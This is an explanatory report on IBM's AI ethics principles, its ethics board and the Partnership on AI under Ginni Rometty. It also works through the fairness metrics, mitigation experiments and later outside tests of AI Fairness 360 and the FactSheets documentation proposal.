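# IBM's AI ethics bodies and tools under Ginni Rometty

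## Rometty's principles and the bodies IBM set up, as IBM's documents describe them

Virginia "Ginni" Rometty was IBM's chief executive from 2012 to April 2020, when Arvind Krishna succeeded her. She stayed on as executive chairman until the end of 2020, when she retired after 39 years with the company. Under her, IBM invested heavily in artificial intelligence, which it sold to other businesses under the name Watson and preferred to call "cognitive computing". As she prepared to leave, an IBM press release quoted in CRN's *IBM Board Appoints CEO Arvind Krishna As Chairman, Replacing Rometty* credited her with making the company the industry's "leading voice in technology ethics and data stewardship".

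The credit rests on a handful of things that IBM founded or published between 2016 and 2020:

- **September 2016:** IBM promises an internal ethics board for AI. In the same month it joins Amazon, Facebook, Google/DeepMind and Microsoft in founding the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for working out good practice.
- **January 2017:** Rometty presents three "Principles for the Cognitive Era" at Davos.
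- **2018:** IBM publishes its Trust and Transparency Principles. Its researchers propose FactSheets, documents in which the supplier of an AI service states its purpose, data, tests, limits and risks. In September they release AI Fairness 360, free software for measuring and reducing bias in machine-learning models.
- **2019:** The AI Ethics Board, IBM's internal committee for reviewing its AI work, receives its mandate.
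- **2020:** IBM gives AI Fairness 360 and two related toolkits to the Linux Foundation, a host of open-source projects, according to IBM (2024).

### The principles of 2017 and 2018

Rometty set out the first version on 17 January 2017, on a panel at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Its three principles were purpose, transparency and skills. In the written version, *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, IBM committed under "purpose" to building technology that would augment human intelligence. It predicted that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency" and would stay within human control. Under "transparency", it committed to making clear when and why it was applying AI, where the main data and expertise behind a system came from, and how it had trained the system. It also affirmed that clients own their business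 models and intellectual property. Under "skills", it committed to helping students, workers and citizens learn to work with the new systems.

Rometty described the principles more loosely on the panel. She spoke of "a symbiotic relationship" between people and machines and said people could always "pull the plug", according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017). Her example was Watson's oncology advisor, which IBM was then introducing in India, China, Thailand, Finland and the Netherlands. TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2017) quotes her as saying, "You get this reach when those principles are followed," so from the first day the principles served as a reason to buy Watson as well as a promise about conduct.

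A year later she went further. In an article for the next Davos meeting, she wrote that a company must explain why its algorithms make the decisions they do, and that if it cannot, its products "shouldn't be on the market". CIO Australia used that line in the headline of *Unexplainable algos?*. She was also urging other leaders to adopt principles of data stewardship and transparency, and wrote in the World Economic Forum's *We need a new era of data responsibility* (2018) that "IBM lives by them".

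The Trust and Transparency Principles of 2018 quote Rometty near the top. They have three headings, different from the earlier set: AI exists to augment human intelligence, data and insights belong to whoever creates them, and new technology, including AI, must be transparent and explainable. Skills was no longer a separate principle but a passage under the first heading, much of it a list of policies IBM wanted from governments. Client ownership, which had been one bullet under transparency in 2017, got its own heading, with long subsections on privacy, encryption, government access and cross-border data flows. The 2018 document omits the earlier prediction about consciousness and the statement that AI should remain within human control.

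The most important additions in 2018 concern explanation and bias. In 2017 IBM had promised to disclose where a system's data came from, but not to explain why the system reached a given answer, and it had not mentioned bias. In 2018 it wrote that AI must be explainable if people are to use it for important decisions, and that companies have an obligation to address bias. Guruduth Banavar, IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, had already covered both ideas in the company's September 2016 paper, *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*. He recommended that every AI system include a means of explaining its output, and gave the control of bias as a main reason. He was also more hopeful about bias. He thought that companies could manage it in AI and that AI could help eliminate many human biases, whereas IBM conceded in 2018 that bias "can never be fully eliminated".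 The 2017 Davos principles look like a simplified version of IBM's earlier published work, and IBM restored part of what was left out in 2018.

Much of the 2018 text is of little use for holding IBM to its word. For example, nobody can test whether a company believes that AI should make everyone better at their jobs. A few sentences make firmer commitments. IBM said it would make clear when and for what purposes it applies AI in the systems it develops and deploys, the major sources of data and expertise behind those systems, and the methods it used to train them. On bias, it wrote that "we therefore continually test our systems and find new data sets".

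Even these promises have gaps. IBM did not say who would receive its disclosures, so a contract appendix that only the client reads might satisfy the wording as well as a public notice would. It also did not name a fairness metric (a number that expresses how differently a dataset or model treats two groups) for its bias tests, set a schedule for them or commit to publishing the results. Outsiders can look for the disclosures, but the testing promise is harder for them to check because they can at most test the finished product for remaining bias.

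The principle headed "Data and insights belong to their creator" is narrower than its heading, because the text underneath is about IBM's clients. They own their data, and IBM will not use it unless they agree. A client is typically a business or an institution such as a hospital. A patient whose records the hospital loads onto IBM's cloud gets no ownership from this principle and must rely on privacy law, which IBM separately undertakes to obey. The principle also does little for a person who posts a photograph online, which matters for the Flickr pictures IBM used in its research on faces.

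A rule like this probably cost IBM little, since IBM sells to businesses and does not make its money from consumers' data. Rometty drew this contrast herself in November 2018, when she blamed "a few dominant consumer-facing platform companies" for a crisis of trust and urged governments to aim regulation at them. Fortune's *A ‘Trust Crisis’* (2018) reported that she named no company, and gave Google and Facebook as examples of the platforms under criticism.

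### The Partnership on AI

Google and Facebook were by then IBM's partners in the Partnership on AI, which the five founding companies had announced on 28 September 2016 as a non-profit that would conduct research, recommend best practices and advance public understanding of AI. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that the companies planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and the rest for academics and non-profits, and that they said the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Apple then joined as a sixth founding member, and the first board, announced in January 2017, had six company representatives and six independents, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union. TechNewsWorld listed Francesca Rossi, the research scientist who leads IBM's work on AI ethics,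 in IBM's seat. The Partnership kept the even split between for-profit and not-for-profit directors in later years.

The Partnership produced little in its first two years. It later opposed the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, advocated special visas for AI researchers, published an educational resource on facial recognition and oversaw a challenge to detect deepfakes. In April 2020 its staff argued against PATTERN, a tool the US Bureau of Prisons was using to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic. But the Partnership rarely discloses which members contributed to a paper, as VentureBeat noted in *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), so readers cannot tell what IBM added to any of this work.

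The sharpest criticism came from a member, the digital-rights organisation Access Now, which resigned in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained of a shrinking role for civil society and wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also wanted bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's output could never match that position.

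Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She pointed to "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as the participation of companies like Facebook and Microsoft in the deepfake challenge. She declined to name the companies involved in the work on fairness and transparency. She said of facial recognition that the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

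Her reply partly answers the second complaint, since a body that seeks consensus and includes both Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union was unlikely to endorse a ban on a product Amazon sells. It does much less to answer the first, because joining a research challenge is not a change in how a company treats the people its products affect, and Lyons gave no example from IBM.

The Partnership on AI has since become much more involved in policy. It has a Policy Steering Committee, it has published six priorities for AI governance in 2026, and its staff have written on the European Union's AI Act and the American government's AI plans. This work may not legally count as lobbying, but the Partnership was far more reticent about policy in 2016. IBM's representation on the board has also shifted toward policy. When Rossi's term ended, the Partnership named Roslyn Docktor, IBM's vice-president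 for technology and science policy, as one of three new directors.

In July 2026, nearly ten years after its founding, the Partnership on AI announced a plan to collect evidence that organisations keep their commitments. Its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes the planned Global AI Progress Hub as a public tracker where organisations will share their actions and progress. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, explained in an announcement of the plan that the field has no lack of principles and that "what it lacks is proof". The organisations supply the entries themselves, so how much proof the hub provides will depend on whether anyone checks them.

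### The AI Ethics Board

Banavar's 2016 paper ended with a set of commitments, the first of which was "an internal IBM Cognitive Ethics Board, to discuss, advise and guide" the ethical development of AI. This wording describes an advisory body. The commitment looks stronger in a case study of IBM published in September 2021 by the World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center, an ethics institute at Santa Clara University. Ganapini (2021), a philosopher who disclosed that she was then working with Rossi's team, quotes it in her summary, *Responsible Use of Technology*, as "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)". The words in brackets are not in the 2016 paper and seem to be a later explanatory addition.

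Accounts of when the board began differ by a year. A Reuters report carried in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) dates IBM's committee to 2018. In IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*, board member Jesus Mantas also traces the board's guidance to work with the World Economic Forum in 2018. But IBM wrote in its five-year review that it "first formed" the board in 2019, and on a separate page that the board "received its mandate in 2019". Ganapini gives the same year for the start of its two co-chairs, Rossi and Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer. 2019 is the better date for a board with the power to decide. A less formal committee may have met in 2018, which would reconcile the accounts, though IBM does not say so in either the review or the separate page.

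In 2024 IBM described the board's mission as "governance and decision-making" over the AI that IBM develops, deploys and uses. In 2021 the board had about 20 members, all heads of departments. A Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees it. Most cases start with what IBM calls focal points, employees in each business unit who are trained in AI ethics and are the first contact for a proposed project. They consider what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for a harmful purpose. If they can manage the risk, they set conditions on the project. Otherwise they escalate it to the board. A project office prepares the board's agenda, and a network of volunteers promotes the principles among colleagues.

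This description dates from 2023 and 2024, and IBM may have added parts of the procedure after Rometty left, but the outline is older. Dillon (2020), in *IBM's 2019 Corporate Responsibility Report*, quotes IBM's account of a board with two co-chairs that "reports to the highest level of the company", and also mentions the "focals".

In two publicly known cases, the board stopped or changed something. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings, and the board declined. Montgomery told Reuters that manual checks would be sufficient and less intrusive, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. It is unclear whether the request came before or after Rometty's handover in April 2020. In the second, larger case, Krishna announced in June 2020 that IBM would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition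 and analysis. The board "was central" to that decision, according to Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee.

Turning away a paying client is some evidence that the board has real power. However, both accounts come from the board's co-chair, and in the second it is hard to separate the board's influence from that of the chief executive and the public argument about policing, which was then at its height. The board is also made up of IBM executives. Rights activists told Reuters that committees of this kind cannot be truly independent, and Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe argued for external oversight instead. In its five-year review, IBM did not name any project the board had refused or say how many it had examined.

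IBM has since renamed the body the Responsible Technology Board and expanded its scope to include other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing. Rossi remains co-chair, now with Betsy Greytok. IBM describes Montgomery's time as co-chair in the past tense.

IBM has also rewritten the principles. On its current page, it states that technology should augment human capabilities, rest on "responsible data governance", and be open and transparent. The second of these replaces the principle that data and insights belong to their creators. The change came late, since the ownership principle still appears in a version of the 2018 principles that IBM updated to mention watsonx, the AI platform it launched in 2023. The new wording is broader in one respect, because responsible collection and use could protect people who are not clients, but it is also much vaguer. A client could accuse IBM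 of breaking a promise not to use the client's data without agreement, but it is hard to see what would count as breaking a principle that data use should be responsible. "Explainable" no longer appears in the headings and is now part of a general requirement of transparency. The page has no equivalent of the 2018 sentence about continual testing for bias, and IBM writes there only that AI systems "should operate fairly within their intended context".

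### Rometty's own part

The order of events suggests that these bodies did not grow from Rometty's principles. Rossi joined IBM in 2015 and gathered 40 colleagues to work on AI ethics, according to *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (Baram, 2021). *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), an article by two writers on technology ethics from the institutions behind the case study, says that this group then researched and published the 2016 paper with its promise of a board. The Partnership grew out of talks among researchers at the founding companies. The photograph accompanying *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) shows the founders at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York, with Rossi representing IBM. All of this happened at least three months before Rometty spoke at Davos, and the main idea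 of her speech, that AI should augment people, was already in Banavar's paper.

Rometty still played a part in the ethics work. Green and Lim write that Rossi arrived "with the mandate to work on AI ethics", and somebody senior must have given it to her, though they do not name the person. The board received its mandate while Rometty was chief executive. She also put her name to an article that set a stricter standard than IBM's official 2018 principles. The principles require explanation where AI helps with important decisions, while the article says that a company that cannot explain its algorithms should not sell them at all. On this evidence, she sponsored and publicly promoted work that IBM's researchers had begun. IBM's claim that she "established" its standing in technology ethics is fair as a description of its reputation, though it would be generous to credit her with the work itself.

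Nearly everything known about how the board operates comes from IBM or from people working with it. The World Economic Forum presented even its case study as a way to encourage other organisations to adopt such methods, not as an audit of IBM. Readers can use these documents to establish what IBM promised and when, and to spot changes in its wording. Judging whether the board alters what IBM sells would take figures for the projects that focal points referred and the board refused. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell a board that stops one bad project in five years from one that stops fifty. Rometty's "IBM lives by them" was a claim about every IBM product and contract, so checking it requires examining the products.

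## AI Fairness 360: how it works and what IBM's experiments found

AI Fairness 360 is the easiest part of IBM's ethics work for outsiders to examine, because anyone can download and run the software. In 2018, IBM promised to test its systems continually for bias. The toolkit shows what IBM's researchers thought such tests should measure and how well they could correct the bias they found, but not whether IBM runs the tests on its own products.

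Researchers in New York and India built the toolkit as a summer project in 2018, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. The first release contained 71 fairness metrics and nine bias mitigation algorithms, which are procedures that change the data, the training or the predictions to improve a metric. Only one of the algorithms came from IBM. The company's main contribution was a common format, in which every algorithm takes a dataset and returns a modified one, so a developer can swap one for another and check for bias at any step.

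### Terms and metrics

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduces the toolkit and defines its terms. A favourable label is an outcome that gives its recipient an advantage, such as getting a loan or a job. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that divides people into groups whose outcomes the user compares. The privileged group is the one that has historically had a systematic advantage. Group fairness means that the groups receive similar treatment or outcomes, and individual fairness means that similar people do. The user has to specify the groups because the software cannot determine who is at a disadvantage. Which group is privileged also depends on the setting, and in IBM's experiment on criminal defendants it is women.

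Suppose a lender receives 100 applications, 60 from a privileged group and 40 from another. It approves 36 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, so the approval rates are 0.6 and 0.3. Some metrics use only these rates, while others also require data on who would have repaid. In the privileged group, 40 of the 60 would repay, and the lender approves 32 of them and 4 of the 20 who would not. In the other group, 15 of the 40 would repay, and the lender approves 9 of them and 3 of the 25 who would not. Among applicants who would repay, the share approved is the true positive rate (TPR), which is 0.8 for the privileged group and 0.6 for the other. Among those who would not repay, the share approved is the false positive rate (FPR), which is 0.2 for the privileged group and 0.12 for the other.

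IBM's experiments used four metrics. In the formulas below, R is a group's rate of favourable outcomes, and p and u denote the privileged and unprivileged groups.

| Metric | Formula | Value at parity | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Rᵤ − Rₚ | 0 | −0.30 |
| Disparate impact | Rᵤ / Rₚ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPRᵤ − TPRₚ | 0 | −0.20 |
| Average odds difference | ½[(FPRᵤ − FPRₚ) + (TPRᵤ − TPRₚ)] | 0 | −0.14 |

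Whether a model appears fair can depend on the metric. If all 12 approvals in the smaller group had gone to people who would repay, its true positive rate would have been 12/15, or 0.8, the same as the privileged group's. The equal opportunity difference would then be zero, but the statistical parity difference would still be −0.30. The average odds difference can be zero even when the model makes more mistakes of both kinds about one group, because a true positive rate gap of −0.2 and a false positive rate gap of +0.2 average to zero. The two metrics that use error rates are also hard to apply in practice, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

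Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe a public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as a disagreement over which metric was right. They also cite a proof that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They include so many metrics because "there is no one best metric relevant for all contexts". They are right, but offering so many also lets a company run the toolkit, choose a metric its model passes, and truthfully report that it tested for bias.

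### Changing the data, the training or the predictions

A developer who controls the training data can use a pre-processing algorithm. Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, is the simplest of these. It leaves every record as it is but gives some records more influence on the model than others. Each combination of group and outcome receives the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

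The numerator is the share of people who would fall into that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually do. In the loan example, 60% of applicants belong to the privileged group and the lender approves 48% of all applicants, which gives these weights:

| Group and outcome | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, approved | 36 | 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.80 | 28.8 |
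| Privileged, refused | 24 | 0.60 × 0.52 / 0.24 = 1.30 | 31.2 |
| Unprivileged, approved | 12 | 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.60 | 19.2 |
| Unprivileged, refused | 28 | 0.40 × 0.52 / 0.28 = 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted approval rate is 28.8/60 = 0.48 in the privileged group and 19.2/40 = 0.48 in the other, so the difference is zero and the ratio is 1. The weighting guarantees this equality in the data, but a model trained on the weighted records may still treat the groups differently, because other features, such as a postcode, can carry information about group membership.

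A developer who can change how the model learns can use an in-processing algorithm instead. One such algorithm, adversarial debiasing, trains two models against each other. The first predicts the outcome, and the second, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output. Training rewards the first model for accuracy and penalises it when the adversary predicts well, which pushes it towards predictions that reveal little about a person's group.

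A developer who has only a finished model, perhaps one bought from a supplier, must adjust its predictions with a post-processing algorithm. One such algorithm, reject option classification, adjusts the predictions the model is least certain about. If a lender approves scores above 0.5, the algorithm might take everyone between 0.4 and 0.6, approve those from the unprivileged group and refuse those from the privileged one. An applicant with a score of 0.45 could then get a loan while another with 0.55 does not, purely because of their groups. This can improve group fairness while directly reducing individual fairness, and for traits such as race or sex it may be unlawful.

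### The 2018 experiments

Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine algorithms on three public datasets. Adult Census Income has 45,222 records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has 1,000 records of good and bad credit risks. The COMPAS dataset has 6,167 records of defendants, and the favourable label means that the defendant did not reoffend. The protected attributes were sex and race, except in German Credit, where they were sex and age.

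The researchers randomly split each dataset 25 times into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test data. They trained logistic regression, random forest and neural network classifiers, though most of the comparisons involve the first two. They used the validation data to choose the cutoff score for the favourable label that gave the highest balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of positive cases and the percentage of negative cases classified correctly, so a classifier cannot do well by always predicting the more common outcome.

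Reweighing and IBM's own algorithm, optimised pre-processing, gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Optimised pre-processing randomly edits features and labels, within limits on how much any one record may change. Both algorithms made the data fairer in all three datasets, and on Adult Census Income the classifiers trained on the altered data were also fairer "without much penalty in accuracy". In a worked example on the same dataset, reweighing changed the statistical parity difference from −0.2021 to −0.0119 on records not used to fit it.

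Reject option classification also improved fairness considerably but reduced accuracy significantly. Bellamy and colleagues call it a decent choice on average for a user who cannot change the data or the training, "although it is brittle". Two other post-processing algorithms, designed to equalise the groups' error rates, had little effect on fairness or accuracy. On COMPAS the improvements were more mixed, though reweighing and reject option classification still did well.

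The fairness metrics varied far more across data splits than accuracy did, and the German Credit dataset gave the most uncertain results. Each of its test sets has only 300 people, so a few decisions can noticeably change the gap between two groups. A company that tests a model on a few hundred customers would face the same problem, so a single good result would be weak evidence that the model is fair.

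The experiments are useful but modest. The comparisons between trained classifiers use charts of averages and standard deviations but no statistical tests, so a phrase like "without much penalty" has no exact meaning. All four metrics measure group fairness, although the toolkit can also measure individual fairness. The datasets are standard research material, not data from IBM's products or clients.

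Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit covers only distributive justice, meaning who receives which benefits, and "clearly" does not capture all of fairness even there. It does not address compensating people for past harm. They also wanted tests on more datasets and situations, and better explanations of the metrics, since the first version could do little more than print each value with a short description.

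### Later tests by outsiders

Independent researchers have since repeated parts of this work, often using IBM's code. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) applied the toolkit's four pre-processing algorithms to the same three datasets and others. The table gives the disparate impact ratio (1 is parity) in the data before and after each algorithm.

| Dataset | Original | Reweighing | Optimised pre-processing | Learning fair representations | Disparate impact remover |
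|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| COMPAS | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| German Credit | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Learning fair representations, which re-encodes records to hide the protected attribute, got a perfect fairness score on German Credit because it labelled all 1,000 applicants as good risks. On COMPAS it cut favourable labels from 2,795 to 161. A developer who looked only at the fairness metric could miss that the data had become useless.

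Oldfield and colleagues also conclude that the disparate impact remover does little, but their figures cannot establish this. The algorithm changes features, not labels, so the ratio in the data has to stay the same, as IBM's paper had pointed out. Their result for reweighing is more informative because they then trained a logistic regression model on Adult Census Income. After reweighing, most of the fairness metrics stayed closer to parity and balanced accuracy was about the same, which agrees with IBM's findings.

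In a larger comparison, reweighing narrowed the gap between groups partly by lowering the privileged group's rate of favourable outcomes. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, three of which are in IBM's toolkit, on five datasets, including IBM's three. In 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, reweighing significantly raised the unprivileged group's rate in 21 and significantly lowered the privileged group's in 22. On average, the unprivileged group's rate rose from 0.348 to 0.385 and the privileged group's fell from 0.489 to 0.446. In the loan example, a lender that gave both groups the 0.48 rate would approve about seven more people in one group and seven fewer in the other.

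Whether this counts against the method depends on why the rates differed. Refusing some members of the privileged group corrects a mistake if the lender had been too generous to them, but if it had been too harsh on the other group, lending more might be the better remedy. The toolkit's metrics cannot be used to determine why the rates differed. Chen and colleagues found that applying a newer method, which is not one of IBM's original nine, to the unprivileged group alone avoided most of the losses. The overall rate of favourable outcomes rose by an average of just 0.01.

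In the most recent comparison, *Where to Intervene?* (2026), Angelozzi and Arcolezi reached a different conclusion from IBM about post-processing. They used the toolkit on models trained with synthetic data, which a program generates with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. Reject option classification and equalised odds were the most reliable methods, although equalised odds had changed little in IBM's tests. Reweighing gave stable improvements but often measurably reduced performance. Across all the methods, mitigation narrowed the equal opportunity gap in 72.6% of paired comparisons and the statistical parity gap in 74.4%, but the gap in accuracy between groups in only 40%.

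The privacy noise may explain part of the disagreement, because post-processing does not have to learn from the noisy data. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since Chen and colleagues used ordinary data and found that equalised odds significantly raised the unprivileged group's rate of favourable outcomes in 22 of 32 tasks. IBM's favourable result for reweighing has held up fairly well, but its ranking of the post-processing algorithms has not. Developers would do better to compare those algorithms on their own data than to rely on the 2018 charts.

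### The 80% threshold

The "disparate impact" ratio takes its name from American discrimination law. According to an IBM tutorial on medical spending, a fair classifier should typically achieve a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which compares each racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate.

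Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that this turns a rule of thumb into a legal test. California officials introduced the rule in 1972 as a quick screen for employment cases, and the 80% threshold was reportedly a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to help choose which employers to investigate, and stated that it was "not intended as a legal definition".

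A court follows a longer procedure. The plaintiff must choose a relevant population for comparison, show a statistical disparity and link it to a particular practice. The defendant can then argue that the practice is a business necessity, which may depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Courts prefer significance tests to the four-fifths rule because the rule ignores sample size. In the loan example, with 36 of 60 and 12 of 40 approved, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 300 times, according to a chi-squared test. With 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 approved, the ratio is still 0.5, but the difference is not statistically significant.

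Passing the threshold is therefore no defence, and failing it does not prove discrimination. The metric also differs from the rule, which concerns employment rather than medical spending and considers each group separately. IBM's experiments put everyone who is not white into one group, so a model could treat one minority badly and still pass if it treated another well.

IBM is only partly to blame for the confusion, since the definition comes from a 2015 academic paper and several other toolkits repeat it. But IBM could have avoided the confusion. Microsoft's toolkit, Fairlearn, calls the same number a "selection rate ratio" and suggests no threshold. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, did not find one, and took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

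A related problem arises when developers aim for a particular ratio. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* highlights the shift from auditing past decisions to optimising future ones. A ratio of 0.95 is some evidence of fairness if nobody was aiming for it, but much weaker evidence if an algorithm adjusted the predictions until they passed.

### Related products, the Linux Foundation and upkeep

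Alongside the free toolkit, IBM launched a paid IBM Cloud service in September 2018 that checks clients' models for bias and explains the models' decisions while they are in use. With AI Fairness 360, developers must load the data, choose the metric and run the test themselves. The toolkit therefore contributed to research and also introduced people to a product IBM sold.

AI Explainability 360 followed in August 2019 and addressed the 2018 principle that AI should be explainable. It is a free collection of methods for explaining why a model reached a decision, which SiliconANGLE (2020) said is hard because neural networks are complex. One of its methods, BRCG, learns short if-then rules that a person can read and check. The project has had less attention lately. On PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* page, developers promised a standard package of that version "soon" and meanwhile offered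 an older one with fewer methods. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the code had last changed in July 2024.

At the end of June 2020, after Rometty's handover, IBM announced that it was donating both toolkits, and a third for defending models against malicious inputs, to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's group for artificial intelligence. AI Business' *Three projects move under the wing of the open source organization* reported that the group's technical committee had voted to host and incubate them. The donation gave the foundation control of the toolkits, as TechTarget's *IBM donates AI ethics tools to Linux Foundation* noted. LF AI (2020) announced in September that they had joined as incubation projects, and its project page still lists AI Fairness 360 as one.

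The toolkit has grown since its launch. Release notes copied by Safety CLI list the addition of a tenth algorithm and the removal of a tutorial on classifying faces by gender, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents 16 methods from version 0.6.1. Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/Trusted-AI/AIF360* lists 74 contributors, which partly fulfills IBM's hope for a "flourishing community".

Upkeep is now slow. The newest version on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, is still 0.6.1, released on 8 April 2024 according to piwheels' *aif360* page. In February 2025, RepositoryStats counted 149 unresolved issues and 56 proposed changes awaiting a decision. However, developers changed the code as recently as November 2025, according to Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* page.

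AI Fairness 360 has been better maintained than most similar software. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 open-source fairness tools and found that developers had worked on only 32% of them within the previous year. AI Fairness 360 would have been in that group in 2024, when it had two releases. But anyone who installs the standard package today gets the version from April 2024, without any later fixes.

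## AI FactSheets and studies of people using IBM's tools

In August 2018, IBM's researchers proposed that suppliers of AI services fill in a FactSheet, which could tell customers the results of any bias tests. A month later, the researchers released AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for measuring bias. IBM also promised that year to disclose the main data and training methods behind its AI, and a FactSheet was an obvious place to do so.

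### The 2018 proposal

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, which companies use in telecommunications, transportation and other industries. In the declaration, a supplier gives written assurance that its product meets a specified standard. The declaration is often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests itself. Certification is stricter because an independent party must do the testing, as American rules require for children's products.

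Other researchers were proposing similar documents for datasets and single models at about the same time. Arnold and colleagues preferred to document the whole service, meaning a function that customers reach over the internet, such as speech-to-text conversion. A service may combine several models trained on many datasets. Customers deal only with the finished product, and they are likely to be software developers who know less about machine learning than the people who built it. Documents about each part would also not be enough, because parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination.

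The proposed questionnaire has five parts:

| Part | Examples of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the service for? Does a person check its output before anyone acts on it? |
| Basic performance | Which datasets and metrics did the supplier use in its tests? Can an outsider verify the results? |
| Safety | Does the supplier know of any bias? Can people who suffer harm get redress? Is the output explainable? |
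| Security | How could someone attack or abuse the service? For which uses is it unsuitable? |
| Lineage | Which data did the supplier train the models on? When did it last update them? |

Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers to break down test results by categories such as age, gender or region. Suppliers could add results later but never remove any, and each change to the service would require a new version of the FactSheet. Suppliers could also answer "Proprietary" where an honest reply would help competitors.

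Two invented examples show what the answers might look like. The first company sells fingerprint checks to makers of electronic locks. It admits that the service works less well for children and manual labourers, offers no redress to people it wrongly rejects, and has no safeguards to stop customers from using it in criminal investigations. The company reports no systematic differences between groups, but it tested for them only on its own employees and other office workers in the building. The second company tracks trending topics on social media. It warns that someone could use the service to monitor anti-government movements, and says it does no bias checks of its own.

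Both companies also write that they do not explain their outputs. A supplier could therefore complete a FactSheet and still fall short of IBM's principle that AI must be explainable, because the form requires honest answers about a product but sets no minimum standard for it.

A more serious weakness, which Arnold and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the proposal lets suppliers choose how to measure and test their own services. They write that suppliers should not have this freedom, because they might pick methods that flatter the results, but their questionnaire asks suppliers which metrics they used and invites them to "briefly justify the choice". Arnold and colleagues want the industry to define each metric so precisely that customers can repeat the tests, which would avoid the "onerous requirement" of third-party testing. Those definitions did not exist in 2018, so AI suppliers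 had no published standard to meet, unlike manufacturers that sign a declaration of conformity. A FactSheet would therefore have been closer to the supplier's own well-organised description of its service.

Unstated test conditions are still a problem. *Eval Factsheets*, from Meta (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), proposes a separate 27-question form for documenting how someone tested an AI system.

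Arnold and colleagues expected FactSheets to start as voluntary and spread through competition, much as energy labels for appliances did. They thought independent certification might follow, but probably only for the highest-stakes uses and a few other categories. Competition would protect buyers more than it would protect other people. In the fingerprint example, the buyer is a lock manufacturer, but the person locked out of the building is a call-centre worker who never chose the service and may never see the FactSheet.

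### The seven-step method

Arnold and colleagues had already doubted that a single list of questions could cover every service. By 2020, IBM's researchers had written FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, and the experience strengthened that doubt. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, concluded that "one size does not fit all" and described how an organisation could design its own. A small FactSheets team leads the work:

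1. Ask the people who will read the FactSheet what they need to know and what they will decide with it.
2. Ask the people who build and run the model what they know about it that others do not.
3. Draw up a template of questions.
4. Fill in the template as a trial.
5. Have the actual data scientists, testers and engineers fill in their own parts.
6. Ask readers in each role what is missing, unnecessary or confusing.
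7. Repeat the process for other audiences, such as regulators or review boards.

Their main example is a model that detects objects in photographs. Developers choosing a model from a catalogue get a template of ten questions about its purpose, data, inputs and accuracy. If a city then wanted to use the model to find broken glass and graffiti in photos that residents send in, its ethics board would need to ask about privacy. It would also need to ask whether crowded streets make damage harder to detect, because that could steer repairs towards richer neighbourhoods.

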